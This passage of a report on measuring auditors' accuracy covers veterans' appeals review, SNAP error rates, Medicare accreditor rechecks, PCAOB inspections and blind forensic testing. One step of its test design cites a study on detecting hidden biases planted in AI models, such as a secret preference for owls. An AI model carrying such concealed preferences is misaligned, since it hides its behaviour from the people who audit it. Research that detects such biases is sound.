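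The method's main weakness is that it covers only the stage an invented person can reach. These applicants never got to an interview, where a manager might behave better or worse. A benefits office that checks identity documents would turn an invented claimant away at the start. Like an impact ratio, the method also can't show whether the employer makes good hiring choices.

### Comparison with what happened later

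Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right. For example, a biopsy confirms or rules out a cancer, and an appeal court upholds or overturns a refusal. The auditor decides in advance which outcome to check and how long to wait, draws a random sample of decisions and finds out what happened in each case.

Auditing is difficult because a decision often determines whether anyone learns if it was right. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, and 50 of the patients have cancer. She sends 100 patients for a biopsy, which finds cancer in 40. An auditor who looks only at the biopsies sees 60 false alarms and no missed cancers. The ten patients she missed appear later in a cancer registry or another hospital's records, so the auditor has to look there.

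Appeals have the same problem. A claimant who receives too much money won't appeal, and one who can't afford a lawyer may not. Cases that reach a court may take years, and by then the caseworker has forgotten them. Ho, Marcus and Ray still think appeals are useful because they can show reviewers which officials or types of claim have unusually many overturned decisions and need a closer look.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

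The best evidence on whether review improves decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. Veterans can appeal to its judges when the government refuses them disability pay or other benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a federal court, which may send the case back to the Board for a new decision.

From 2003 to 2016, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran saw it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare the reviewed decisions with the rest. If the review had worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have sent fewer back. The review had no appreciable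 effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a small sample as the explanation.

Throughout this period, the Board reported that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), when veterans appealed decisions that the review team had passed as free of error, the court still sent back nearly three quarters of them.

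#### What counted as an error

GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) found that the Board's accuracy measure at the time included mistakes of format, which count as superficial findings in this report. The Board later moved to counting errors that would change the result on appeal, but in practice its reviewers became more lenient than that standard.

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony on behalf of GAO, describes a more recent version. Reviewers look for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. A reviewer who thinks she has found one takes it to a team meeting, and it counts only if most of the team and its head agree. In fiscal year 2022, the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the Board's newer appeals process, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Yet the court sent back, in whole or in part, over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed to it between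 2019 and 2022.

Both figures can be true because they measure different things. About three quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanation. If a judge rejects a veteran's account of how he hurt his knee without explaining why, a reviewer may find no undebatable error, since the judge was entitled to disbelieve him. But the court can't tell whether the judge had a good reason.

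The figures also cover different cases. If veterans appealed 8,000 of 100,000 decisions and the court returned 80% of those appealed, it would have returned 6,400, or 6.4% of all decisions. An accuracy rate of 92% would then be plausible if every other decision were sound. There is little reason to assume they were, because the Board's reviewers found errors about as often in decisions that nobody appealed as in the whole caseload.

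The Board objects that the court rarely rules that the veteran should have won, that the law doesn't define an adequate explanation, and that lawyers for the two sides often agree to return a case before a judge has looked at it. These are fair reasons not to call the 80% an error rate, but court officials told GAO that such agreements generally involve acknowledging that the Board made an error or needs more information. A veteran who waits another year for a proper explanation suffers some harm even if he loses again.

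#### Why the review changed nothing

Each error the attorneys recorded lowered the score that the Board showed to Congress. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that this conflict of interest made the review ineffective. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with "the appearance of accuracy". David Ames used to run the review office and designed a pilot of an alternative, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his opinions can't have affected the random selection of cases.

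Some of the failure may also be in how errors are corrected. Curda found that judges could ignore the reviewers' memos, and that the Board didn't check whether they had fixed an error before the decision went out. One official calculated the accuracy rate and no one checked the work, and the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

According to GAO, the Board has had a written procedure for the calculation since December 2024 and now calls the figure a "quality assurance rate". The court's results have hardly changed. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, reported in May 2026 that the court still returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews.

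An auditor can test any internal review programme in the same way, as long as the programme selects cases at random. If appeal bodies overturn decisions that passed review as often as unreviewed ones, the programme's standard is too lenient or nobody is acting on its findings.

### Food inspectors who checked each other

A different kind of review, by peers, did change decisions. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, Ho and the health department randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors inspected restaurants one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. One of the pair led each inspection, but both scored the violations separately before comparing notes. The group met weekly to discuss the rules that had caused the most confusion.

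The paired visits were a noise audit in real kitchens. The two inspectors saw the same conditions but disagreed about which violations to cite about 60% of the time. Sometimes they agreed about the risk to diners but not about how to classify it under the code, which runs to nearly 800 pages.

More importantly, in a comparison of more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone, peer review increased the number of violations detected by 17–19%. Ho and the department's Becky Elias explain in an article on the trial that the increase came mainly from inspectors who had rarely cited anyone, so the differences between inspectors shrank. Some of what inspectors learned was practical. For example, one inspector with 18 years' experience always asked delis to take the meat slicer apart, because a slicer that looks spotless can be filthy inside.

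Some of the extra violations cited could have been trivial, because the trial compared inspectors with each other and not with an independent record of what was wrong in each kitchen. The trial also tested the visits and the weekly meetings together, so their separate effects are unknown. The department found the results convincing enough to keep peer review.

The two programmes differed in too many ways to show that colleagues make better reviewers than a central office. The inspectors reached their own view before hearing a colleague's, discussed it immediately and had no published score to defend, while the Board's attorneys read a finished draft and sent a memo. The Board's programme also faced a harder test, because an outside court judged the results. Many more trials have studied feedback to professionals in health care, and the section on correction describes them.

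### Food assistance and the states that measured themselves

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 40 million Americans buy food. State offices decide who gets benefits and how much, and until now the federal government has paid for them all. Each state checks the accuracy of its payments by drawing a random sample of cases every month. Its own quality control staff interview the households again and check their income with employers and other sources. Federal staff recheck some of these reviews, and the US Department of Agriculture uses the differences to adjust the state's error rate.

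The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they can't cancel out. If an office that pays out $10,000 gives one family $300 too much and another $300 too little, its error rate is 6%. Errors below a monthly threshold, $57 in fiscal year 2025, don't count.

Random samples, fresh evidence and a second check make this a strong design on paper, but the states being graded did the first review and had a financial stake in the result. States with the worst rates could owe penalties, and for years those with the best and most improved rates shared $24 million a year in bonuses.

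In 2015 the department's inspector general reported that states had been using consultants and error review committees to lower their error rates. The department then found problems with the data from 42 of 53 state agencies and published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The Justice Department alleged that one consultant, Julie Osnes Consulting, had taught state reviewers to look for reasons to drop cases from the sample when they contained errors, and to ask families leading questions. Virginia and Wisconsin each settled for about $7 million in 2017. Texas and Florida later paid more than $15 million each, and the consultant also settled.

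A committee can bias the error rate without falsifying any files if it rechecks only the cases in which reviewers found errors. Suppose reviewers find errors in 80 of 1,000 cases, and the committee then finds acceptable explanations for 30 of them. The error rate falls from 8% to 5%. Even if every explanation is genuine, the new rate may be too low, because nobody rechecked the other 920 cases for errors the reviewers missed. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has the same bias in its procedure, since a reviewer needs her colleagues' agreement to record an error but not to pass a decision.

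A review sample can also overstate an agency's accuracy by accident. At the agency that makes the first decision on veterans' claims, GAO found that the sample contained too few of the claims that had moved between regional offices. Those claims had more errors than others, so the published accuracy rate may have been too high.

#### What the 2025 law changes

Congress abolished the SNAP bonuses in 2018, which removed one reason for states to understate errors. The budget law it passed in July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, created a much larger one. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and each state's share will depend on its error rate.

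| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national rate was 10.9% in fiscal year 2024, which gives many states reason to worry. A state that pays out $4 billion a year would pay nothing at a rate of 5.9% but $200 million at 6.1%, more than eight times the national total of the old bonuses for accurate payments. A large state reviews only about 1,000 cases a year, so chance alone can move its rate by a point or more in either direction.

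A state can lower its payment error rate for food assistance by training its staff and checking wages against payroll data, as Congress intended. It can also pressure its reviewers to report fewer errors. Or it can demand more documents and refuse doubtful claims, because the rate covers only households that receive benefits. Wrongful refusals are counted in a separate measure that doesn't affect what the state owes. Ending a family's benefits over a missing payslip could therefore lower the state's error rate.

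The law lets states with an error rate of about 13.3% or more in 2025 or 2026 start paying one or two years later, which rewards some bad results. In the first year, a state at 14% may pay nothing while a state at 12% pays 15% of its benefits.

Federal staff could protect the measure by reviewing their own random sample before seeing the state's findings, and by including refused claims. That would cost more, but the present recheck seems too limited when hundreds of millions of dollars depend on a single state's rate.

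### Staff who work with a score

When a caseworker sees a software score before deciding, the auditor has to find out what the score did to her decision. The final decisions alone can't show this, so the office needs to log several things for every case:

- the score or advice, the software version and the time the caseworker saw it
- her own view before she saw it, if the office can afford the extra step
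- the final decision, and whether it departed from the advice
- her reason for departing from it
- the outcome, including any appeal

Many systems keep only the latest entry, so an override erases the advice. The auditor should check this before the audit period begins.

The share of advice that staff override is easy to calculate but hard to interpret by itself. Staff who override 2% of scores may have an excellent tool, or they may be clicking "accept" without reading. To tell the difference, the auditor needs to compare errors with and without the tool. The best way is to hide the score in a random half of cases while the software still calculates it. Reviewers who see neither the score nor the decision then establish the right answer in both halves. If hiding the score would endanger people, the auditor can instead give staff closed files, some with the score and some without.

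Here is an invented result for 1,000 claims in each half. The software gives wrong advice on 100 claims in each.

| Who decides | Errors when the advice is wrong (100 claims) | Errors when the advice is right (900 claims) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can't see the advice | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Staff who can see it | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Software alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The tool seems to make almost no difference to the total number of errors, since the gap between 115 and 120 is well within chance. The auditor can learn much more from the columns. Good advice prevented 35 errors, while bad advice led staff into 30 that they would otherwise have avoided. This second effect, called automation bias, is too large here to be due to chance. Staff overrode the advice 75 times, rightly in 30 cases and wrongly in 45.

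The software alone made the fewest errors, but the office may still have reason to keep the staff, because the software's 100 errors might include a few evictions that any caseworker would have prevented. The auditor should therefore weight errors by the harm they cause, and break down the wrong overrides by group to check for discrimination.

Experts sometimes follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% and 45% of the time, respectively. An office that relies on its staff to catch the software's mistakes should measure how often they do, and repeat the measurement when the software improves, because people who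 rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

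## Checking the auditors by inspecting again

When an auditor gives an office a clean report, either the office is sound or she missed something, and the report can't show which. One way to find out is to have someone else repeat the audit independently.

Suppose Ruth audits a benefits office and reports 30 serious faults. Ines then audits the same office without seeing Ruth's report and finds 40, including 24 that Ruth reported. Ruth therefore found 60% of the faults that Ines found (24 of 40). If Ruth did equally well on the faults Ines missed, her 30 findings are 60% of the total, and the office has about 30 / 0.6 = 50 faults. The two lists contain 46 different faults (30 + 40 − 24), so both auditors missed about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

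The calculation assumes that Ruth is no more likely to find the faults Ines finds than the ones Ines misses. If the office has another 50 faults that neither woman would recognise, their lists will not change and the estimated total will still be 50. Ruth's true detection rate would then be 30%, not 60%. Auditors often miss the same things, so a second inspection tends to overstate the first auditor's detection rate. The estimated rate is also rough, since 24 out of 40 is consistent with a rate from about 45% to 74%.

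### How a second inspection can mislead

The office may change between the visits. If a software update in March introduced a fault, it would be wrong to count it as missed by an auditor who left in February. Repairs cause the opposite error, because nobody will count a fault that Ruth overlooked and the office fixed before Ines arrived. Closed case files avoid both problems, since Ines can read exactly what Ruth read. For a building or a chimney, the second team has to come soon and without warning, as the engineers in Gujarat did, and should try to establish when each fault began.

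The cases chosen for rechecking may also be unusual. Suppose a regulator receives complaints about 100 of 1,000 audited offices and sends second teams only to those 100. The teams find that the auditors missed a serious fault at 50 of them. If the auditors missed one at only 5% of the other 900, they missed one at 9.5% of all the offices, not 50%. Rechecking only the cases in which the first reviewer found errors causes a different bias, as it did in some states' food assistance reviews.

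The second inspector may also be wrong. Suppose Ruth passes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are unlawful. Ines inspects them again and catches eight of the 10, but she also wrongly objects to 2% of the 990 lawful ones, or about 20. Ruth is therefore right in about 20 of their roughly 28 disagreements. If unlawful decisions were rarer, Ines's mistakes would make up an even larger share. A third person should settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as Ruth's misses, as in a blind second review of case files.

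### Hospitals that had just been inspected

The longest series of second inspections described here comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. A hospital must meet federal safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. State inspectors can check this, or the hospital can hire a government-approved private accreditor. In 2021, 82% of hospitals in Medicare relied on accreditors.

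The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, used to send state inspectors to a sample of these hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors carried out a full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found. For each "condition-level" deficiency they reported, meaning that the hospital failed one of Medicare's conditions as a whole, CMS checked whether the accreditor had reported anything comparable. A milder version of the same finding counted as a match.

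CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the results for fiscal year 2019, the last full year. The final column is calculated from its figures.

| Type of facility | Rechecked | Seriously deficient | Accreditor missed a serious deficiency | Official "disparity rate" | Share of deficient facilities with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
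| Small rural hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |

The official rate divides the misses by all the facilities in the sample, including those with no serious deficiencies to miss, so it makes the accreditors of home health agencies look five times better than those of hospitals. But both groups of accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency at 88% of the facilities that had any. A smaller share of home health agencies had serious deficiencies, largely because they treat patients at home and have no hospital building to inspect.

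In fiscal year 2020, inspectors rechecked 40 hospitals before the pandemic stopped the programme in March. They found serious deficiencies at 19, and the accreditors had missed at least one at 18 of those. Over the two years, accreditors missed a serious deficiency at 60 of the 67 hospitals where inspectors found any, or 90%. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be from about 80% to 95%.

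#### Why 90% is not the share of faults missed

A hospital counts as a miss if its accreditor overlooked even one of several serious deficiencies, so accreditors could find most individual faults and still have a miss at nearly every deficient hospital. State inspectors recorded 960 fire-safety breaches, counted by category (such as sprinklers or smoke barriers), in the 139 hospitals. CMS's percentages imply that the accreditors missed about 35% of these. If an accreditor has a 35% chance of missing each fault, independently of the others, its chance of missing at least one of five is 1 − 0.65^5 = 88%.

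The comparison also leaves out serious deficiencies that accreditors found but state inspectors overlooked, so nobody can use these figures to estimate the total number of faults, as with Ruth and Ines.

CMS acknowledges that some conditions may have changed during the 60 days. Such a change is more plausible for a badly kept medicine cupboard than for a missing smoke barrier, and faults in fire and smoke barriers were the most common fire safety problems that accreditors missed. Accreditors also missed serious deficiencies unrelated to the building at about a quarter of the rechecked hospitals.

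Hospitals may also have been better prepared for the accreditor's inspection. A CMS fact sheet (2026) says that some accreditors told facilities when they were coming, which is against CMS policy. Some also sold consulting to the facilities they accredited, often just before an inspection.

In 2004, GAO reported that the main hospital accreditor, now called the Joint Commission, had failed to identify most of the hospitals where state inspectors found deficiencies. In fiscal year 2019, it missed serious deficiencies at 37 of 43 such hospitals.

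During much of this time, CMS also graded accreditors on tasks such as notifying facilities promptly and keeping a database up to date. From 2017 to 2019, their average scores on the measures it later retired ranged from 85% to 99%. CMS recognised in 2020 that these measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected facilities.

#### Watching the accreditor instead

These second inspections will return in a different form. Under CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a rule that takes effect in June 2027, state staff will accompany the accreditor and evaluate its work as it inspects. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), the change is meant to reduce the burden on hospitals, which will no longer go through two full inspections in two months. An accreditor with a poor score will have to submit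 a correction plan that the public can see.

With direct observation, both teams see the hospital on the same day, so changes between visits can't explain a disagreement. An observer can also see why an accreditor misses a fault. For example, its inspector may never look above the ceiling tiles, where smoke barriers often have holes.

But the accreditor knows that someone is watching, so a good score will show that its inspectors can do the job properly, not that they do so when unobserved. The auditors who reported false readings in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, so an observer beside them would probably have seen excellent work. A memo from CMS (2026) says that a "process disparity rate" will replace the old rate. The new rate will measure the inspection process and no longer what the accreditor missed.

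The government could use both methods. Even 50 unannounced repeat inspections a year, spread across all the accreditors, would show whether those that do well under observation also do well when unobserved.

### Reopening the files of company auditors

The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, reviews auditors' work rather than auditing the companies again. Its inspectors choose some of an audit firm's finished audits, read parts of the files and question the audit team. An audit appears in Part I.A of the inspection report if the inspectors conclude that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support the audit opinion.

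An audit can be deficient when the accounts are accurate. If an auditor never confirms that a company has the $50 million it reports in the bank, her audit is deficient even if the money is there. An auditor can also follow every step correctly and still miss false accounts because a forged bank letter deceived her.

The deficiency rate for the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rose from 12% for 2020 to 16% for 2021 and 26% for 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% for 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The regulator published the results of its 2025 inspections in August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the four firms' combined rate had fallen to 8%, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of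 34% and 33%.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and concludes that the audits, the method of inspection or the regulator's attitude must have changed. Statistics can't show which of these changed, but Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes the board and the inspection programme as mostly reconstituted.

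Auditors and their regulator both have an interest in attributing lower deficiency rates to better audits. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, treats the lower rates as a sign of meaningful progress. When the rate fell the year before, the PCAOB linked the improvement to its own "focused efforts". A regulator whose success depends on finding fewer deficiencies is in a similar position to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which graded its own decisions.

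Some evidence suggests that inspectors have not become lenient everywhere. They found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That was down from more than 75% in 2024, but still high. But these inspections belong to a separate programme, so they don't show how strict inspectors were with the largest firms.

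A better test would be to give the current inspectors a sample of the 2023 files without the earlier results. If they passed many of the audits that their predecessors had called deficient, the standard would have changed. If they found the same faults, the improvement would probably be real.

The rate for a single firm is less reliable still. Inspectors reviewed 64 of PwC's audits in 2025 and found six deficient, or about 9%. Even if the 64 had been a random sample, the rate for all PwC's audits could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%, so an investor has no good reason to prefer PwC to KPMG, which had a rate of 13%. But the regulator selects many audits because they look risky, which probably makes the rate higher than for audits in general.

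### Who finds fraud first

Another way to judge auditors is to look at who discovered known failures. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), does this for people who steal from or cheat their employers. It covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

A tip was the first sign of 43% of these frauds. Internal auditors found 15% and managers reviewing the work found 13%. External auditors were the first to find only 2–3%, although 83% of the organisations had external audits of their accounts.

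This doesn't mean that external auditors detect only 2–3% of frauds, because once a colleague has reported a thief, the auditor can no longer be the first to detect the fraud. Auditors are there to check a company's accounts, and the median loss of $104,000 can be too small to matter to those of a large company. The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody found and frauds that people didn't attempt because an auditor was coming. Its cases come from investigators who chose to take part, and ACFE says that they don't cover all fraud.

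The survey does give good reason not to treat a clean external audit as evidence that nobody is stealing. It also suggests where an auditor of decisions should look. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. In a benefits office, the equivalents are caseworkers, claimants and perhaps the firm that prints the letters. An auditor who reads a few hundred complaints before drawing her sample may learn about a fault that none of her tests would have covered.

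Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud discovered it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for organisations without one. Their median loss was $100,000, compared with $150,000. Better-run organisations may be more likely to have a hotline, so the hotline may not be the only cause of these differences.

### New York checks the city's checks

The clearest example of re-inspecting the same cases for algorithms is an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. It examined how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, the law on hiring software, from July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential cases, DLA Piper reports.

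According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that offers such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

If the one violation the city had found was among the 17, the city's detection rate was 1 in 17, or 6%, if all of them were real, and 20% if only five were. Nobody knows which is closer, because the city declined to investigate them all fully, though it said it might review selected ones. The Comptroller found that city staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which clearly weakens the city's review but doesn't affect the state's findings.

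The 32 companies were also unusual because they came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with posted audits. The sample therefore excluded employers that had posted nothing, which were the great majority in *Null Compliance*. This makes the comparison weak evidence of how many employers in the city break the law.

The state auditors' findings are even weaker evidence of whether the hiring tools discriminate. The auditors were testing the enforcement of an audit law that sets no minimum impact ratio, and a fair tool may still get a flawed audit. To learn what the bias auditors missed, a second team would need the applicants' records so that it could recalculate the ratios and look for kinds of discrimination that the ratios don't measure.

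The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's complaint system by calling its 311 hotline about hiring software. In 75% of the calls, the complaint never reached the department responsible for the law. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but if most complaints never reach the department, they provide little evidence either way.

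The city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, stricter reviews of bias audits and more use of technical experts. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The second refusal seems more serious, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell that software rejected her.

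### Platform audits and the European Commission

The European Commission's decisions under the Digital Services Act could also be used to check platforms' auditors, because the Commission and the auditors assess compliance with the same duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. X's blue tick misled users about whether X had verified an account, its advertisement library did not meet the act's requirements, and X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

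For each duty, the auditor may have flagged a problem, passed the platform or issued a disclaimer, which means declining to give an opinion. If the Commission later finds a breach, a flag counts as a detection and a pass as an apparent miss. A disclaimer should also count as a failure to detect, since the audit did not report the breach. Suppose the Commission finds ten breaches, and the auditors had flagged a problem in three cases, passed the platform in two and issued disclaimers in five. Leaving out the disclaimers gives a detection rate of 60%, but people who relied on the audits learned about only 30% of the breaches.

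This comparison is currently hard to make, as with the duties on systemic risk. FTI flagged them in X's first audit, and BDO, which X hired next, gave no opinion on them. The December 2025 fine did not cover these duties, so it can't show whether FTI was right.

The decision would be a poor test of the first audit even on the three duties it covered. The Commission opened its case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary view on all three breaches in July 2024, months before FTI's report became public. The auditor could have read that view before finishing her report, so if she flagged the breaches, she may have been following the Commission. By contrast, the state inspectors in the Medicare programme did not know the first result when they inspected.

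The Commission investigates where it suspects a breach, so its cases aren't typical. A court may later overturn its decision. And if a platform promises changes, the Commission can close the case without deciding whether the platform broke the law, which leaves no finding to compare with the audit.

The main problem is that there are too few cases to estimate a detection rate. Three breaches at one platform can't represent an industry in which 19 platforms and search engines published first audits. Even if the Commission had found ten breaches and auditors had flagged five of them, the true rate could be from about 24% to 76%. For now, each decision is more useful as a case study. When the Commission finds a breach that an auditor passed, someone should read the audit report to see which test the auditor ran and why it missed the problem.

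### What each figure can support

| Programme | What someone rechecked | Result | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare hospitals, fiscal years 2019 and 2020 | 139 hospitals, through a full inspection within 60 days | Accreditors missed a serious deficiency at 60 of 67 deficient hospitals (90%) | An accredited hospital may well have a serious fault that its accreditor did not report. It doesn't show that accreditors miss 90% of faults. |
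| US company audits by the four largest firms, 2025 | Parts of selected audit files | 8% deficient, down from 20% in 2024 | How often inspectors thought the evidence was too thin in the audits they chose. It doesn't show how often accounts are false. |
| US brokerage audits, 2025 | Selected audits | 66% had faults | Poor work is common in the audits inspected. |
| Occupational fraud, 2024–2025 | Nothing; investigators reported who first found 2,402 known frauds | External auditors 2–3%, tips 43% | A clean external audit is weak evidence that there is no fraud. It gives no detection rate. |
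| New York City hiring law, 2023–2025 | The city's review of 32 companies' posted audits | City found one violation, state at least 17 potential ones | The city's review was probably too lenient. It doesn't show whether the hiring tools are fair. |
| EU platform audits and the fine on X, 2025 | Three duties at one platform | Too few cases for a rate | Lessons from individual cases |

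## Planting known faults to test auditors

To test an auditor, someone can plant known faults in a caseload or a system, without telling the auditor what they are, and count how many the auditor reports. The tester has a full list of the planted faults, so they can count the ones the auditor misses. A second inspection doesn't provide a full list, which means nobody can count the faults that both auditors miss.

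### Blind cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has tested its staff with planted cases since 2015. Most crime laboratories label their test samples as tests, so analysts may take more care with them than usual. In Houston, a quality team from outside the laboratory sections invents cases and mixes them into the ordinary work. For a drink-driving case, the team buys blood with a known alcohol level, makes up a driver and an offence, and sends in the kit as if a police officer had filled it in. By 2018 the team aimed to make invented cases about 5% of each section's work.

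*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports on the program's first three years. The team submitted 973 cases, and analysts had completed 901 of them by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. By the rule of three, the rate of unsatisfactory results for cases of this kind is below about 0.3%.

Analysts recognised 51 of the cases (about 6%) as tests. Clues included handwriting on some forms that was too neat for a police officer and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who correctly spots a test and charges $1 for a wrong guess. It uses the analysts' reasons to make later tests more realistic.

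The blind cases also exposed weak procedures. One analyst captured only part of some text messages on a phone, and in another case two people overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination. The laboratory changed its procedures after both mistakes. It rated all 901 cases satisfactory, evidently including these two, so a satisfactory rating did not rule out a mistake.

The quality team also made mistakes. It contaminated a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in it. Anyone who plants faults should therefore check an unexpected answer before marking it wrong.

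The blood samples cost about $29,000 in 2018, and supplies for all the other sections together cost just over $1,100. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* says the laboratory ran the programme without a substantial budget increase, but warns that smaller laboratories with no quality team would find this harder. The programme is still running, and Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) lists blind cases from 2025 in fields including toxicology, DNA and firearms.

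#### What to do with "inconclusive"

Whether a test record looks perfect depends partly on how inconclusive answers are scored. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 blind cases in which examiners compared fired bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched two items from different guns and never ruled out a true match, but they reached no conclusion on 31% of the pairs from the same gun and 74% of those from different guns.

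The laboratory counts "inconclusive" as satisfactory if the marks are too poor to support an answer, and it had made some of the pairs difficult on purpose. This is a fair way to judge an examiner's caution, but a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet needs the examiner to rule that gun out. The examiners did this for only about a quarter of the pairs from different guns. Test results should therefore show right, wrong and undecided answers separately, and tests of detection should count an undecided answer on a planted fault as a miss.

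The fingerprint section's results also depend on which errors are counted. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) found no false matches but did find other kinds of error. The study covered 376 prints in 144 blind cases, according to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics.

The difficulty of a test matters as much as how it is scored. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examine the non-blind commercial tests that many firearms examiners take. Error rates are usually 1% or less. In one 2023 test, however, three of the four questioned bullets came from a different gun that was similar enough to the known one to make the comparison hard, and examiners wrongly matched those bullets to the known gun 19% of the time. The president of the testing company has acknowledged commercial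 pressure to make the tests easier, which is a good reason not to let the people being tested choose or pay the person who plants the faults.

### Designing a test for auditors

The same design can test the auditor of a benefits office:

1. The person commissioning the test chooses faults from the list of disqualifying failures, such as a doubled income or a refusal with no basis in the statute. A missing date would show only whether the auditor notices missing dates.
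2. Someone independent of both the office and the auditor plants the faults in copies of closed files, so that no claimant loses money, and keeps a sealed list. To test an audit of software, she alters a copy of the program.
3. She adds clean files that look just as suspicious. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, for example, 89 of the 317 blind samples contained no alcohol.
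4. She defines a detection before the test begins. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which tests ways to find hidden biases in AI models, gives a useful example of a strict rule. If a model secretly prefers owls, the auditor has to name owls, and "the model seems biased" counts as a miss.
5. She scores grave and lesser faults separately.

The auditor can know that some files are planted, as the analysts in Houston do, provided she can't tell which ones. Telling her beforehand also avoids a dispute about deception when she sees her score.

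Suppose an auditor reads 100 such files and gets these results.

| Files | Number | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave faults | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1% to 72% |
| Lesser faults | 15 | 13 | 87% | 60% to 98% |
| All planted faults | 20 | 14 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| Clean files | 80 | 4 | 5% | 1% to 12% |

She missed four of the five faults that could have led to someone losing their home, which the overall detection rate of 70% does not show. The clean files matter because an auditor who flagged everything would find all 20 faults without telling faulty files from clean ones.

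The interval for the overall rate is wide because only 20 faults were planted. If the auditor's true detection rate were 46%, she would still find 14 or more of the 20 about 2.5% of the time. If it were 88%, she would find 14 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. If she found 56 of 80 planted faults, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to about 59% to 80%. A commissioner who cares most about grave faults should therefore plant more of them, even if they are rare in real files.

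### Estimating what two teams both missed

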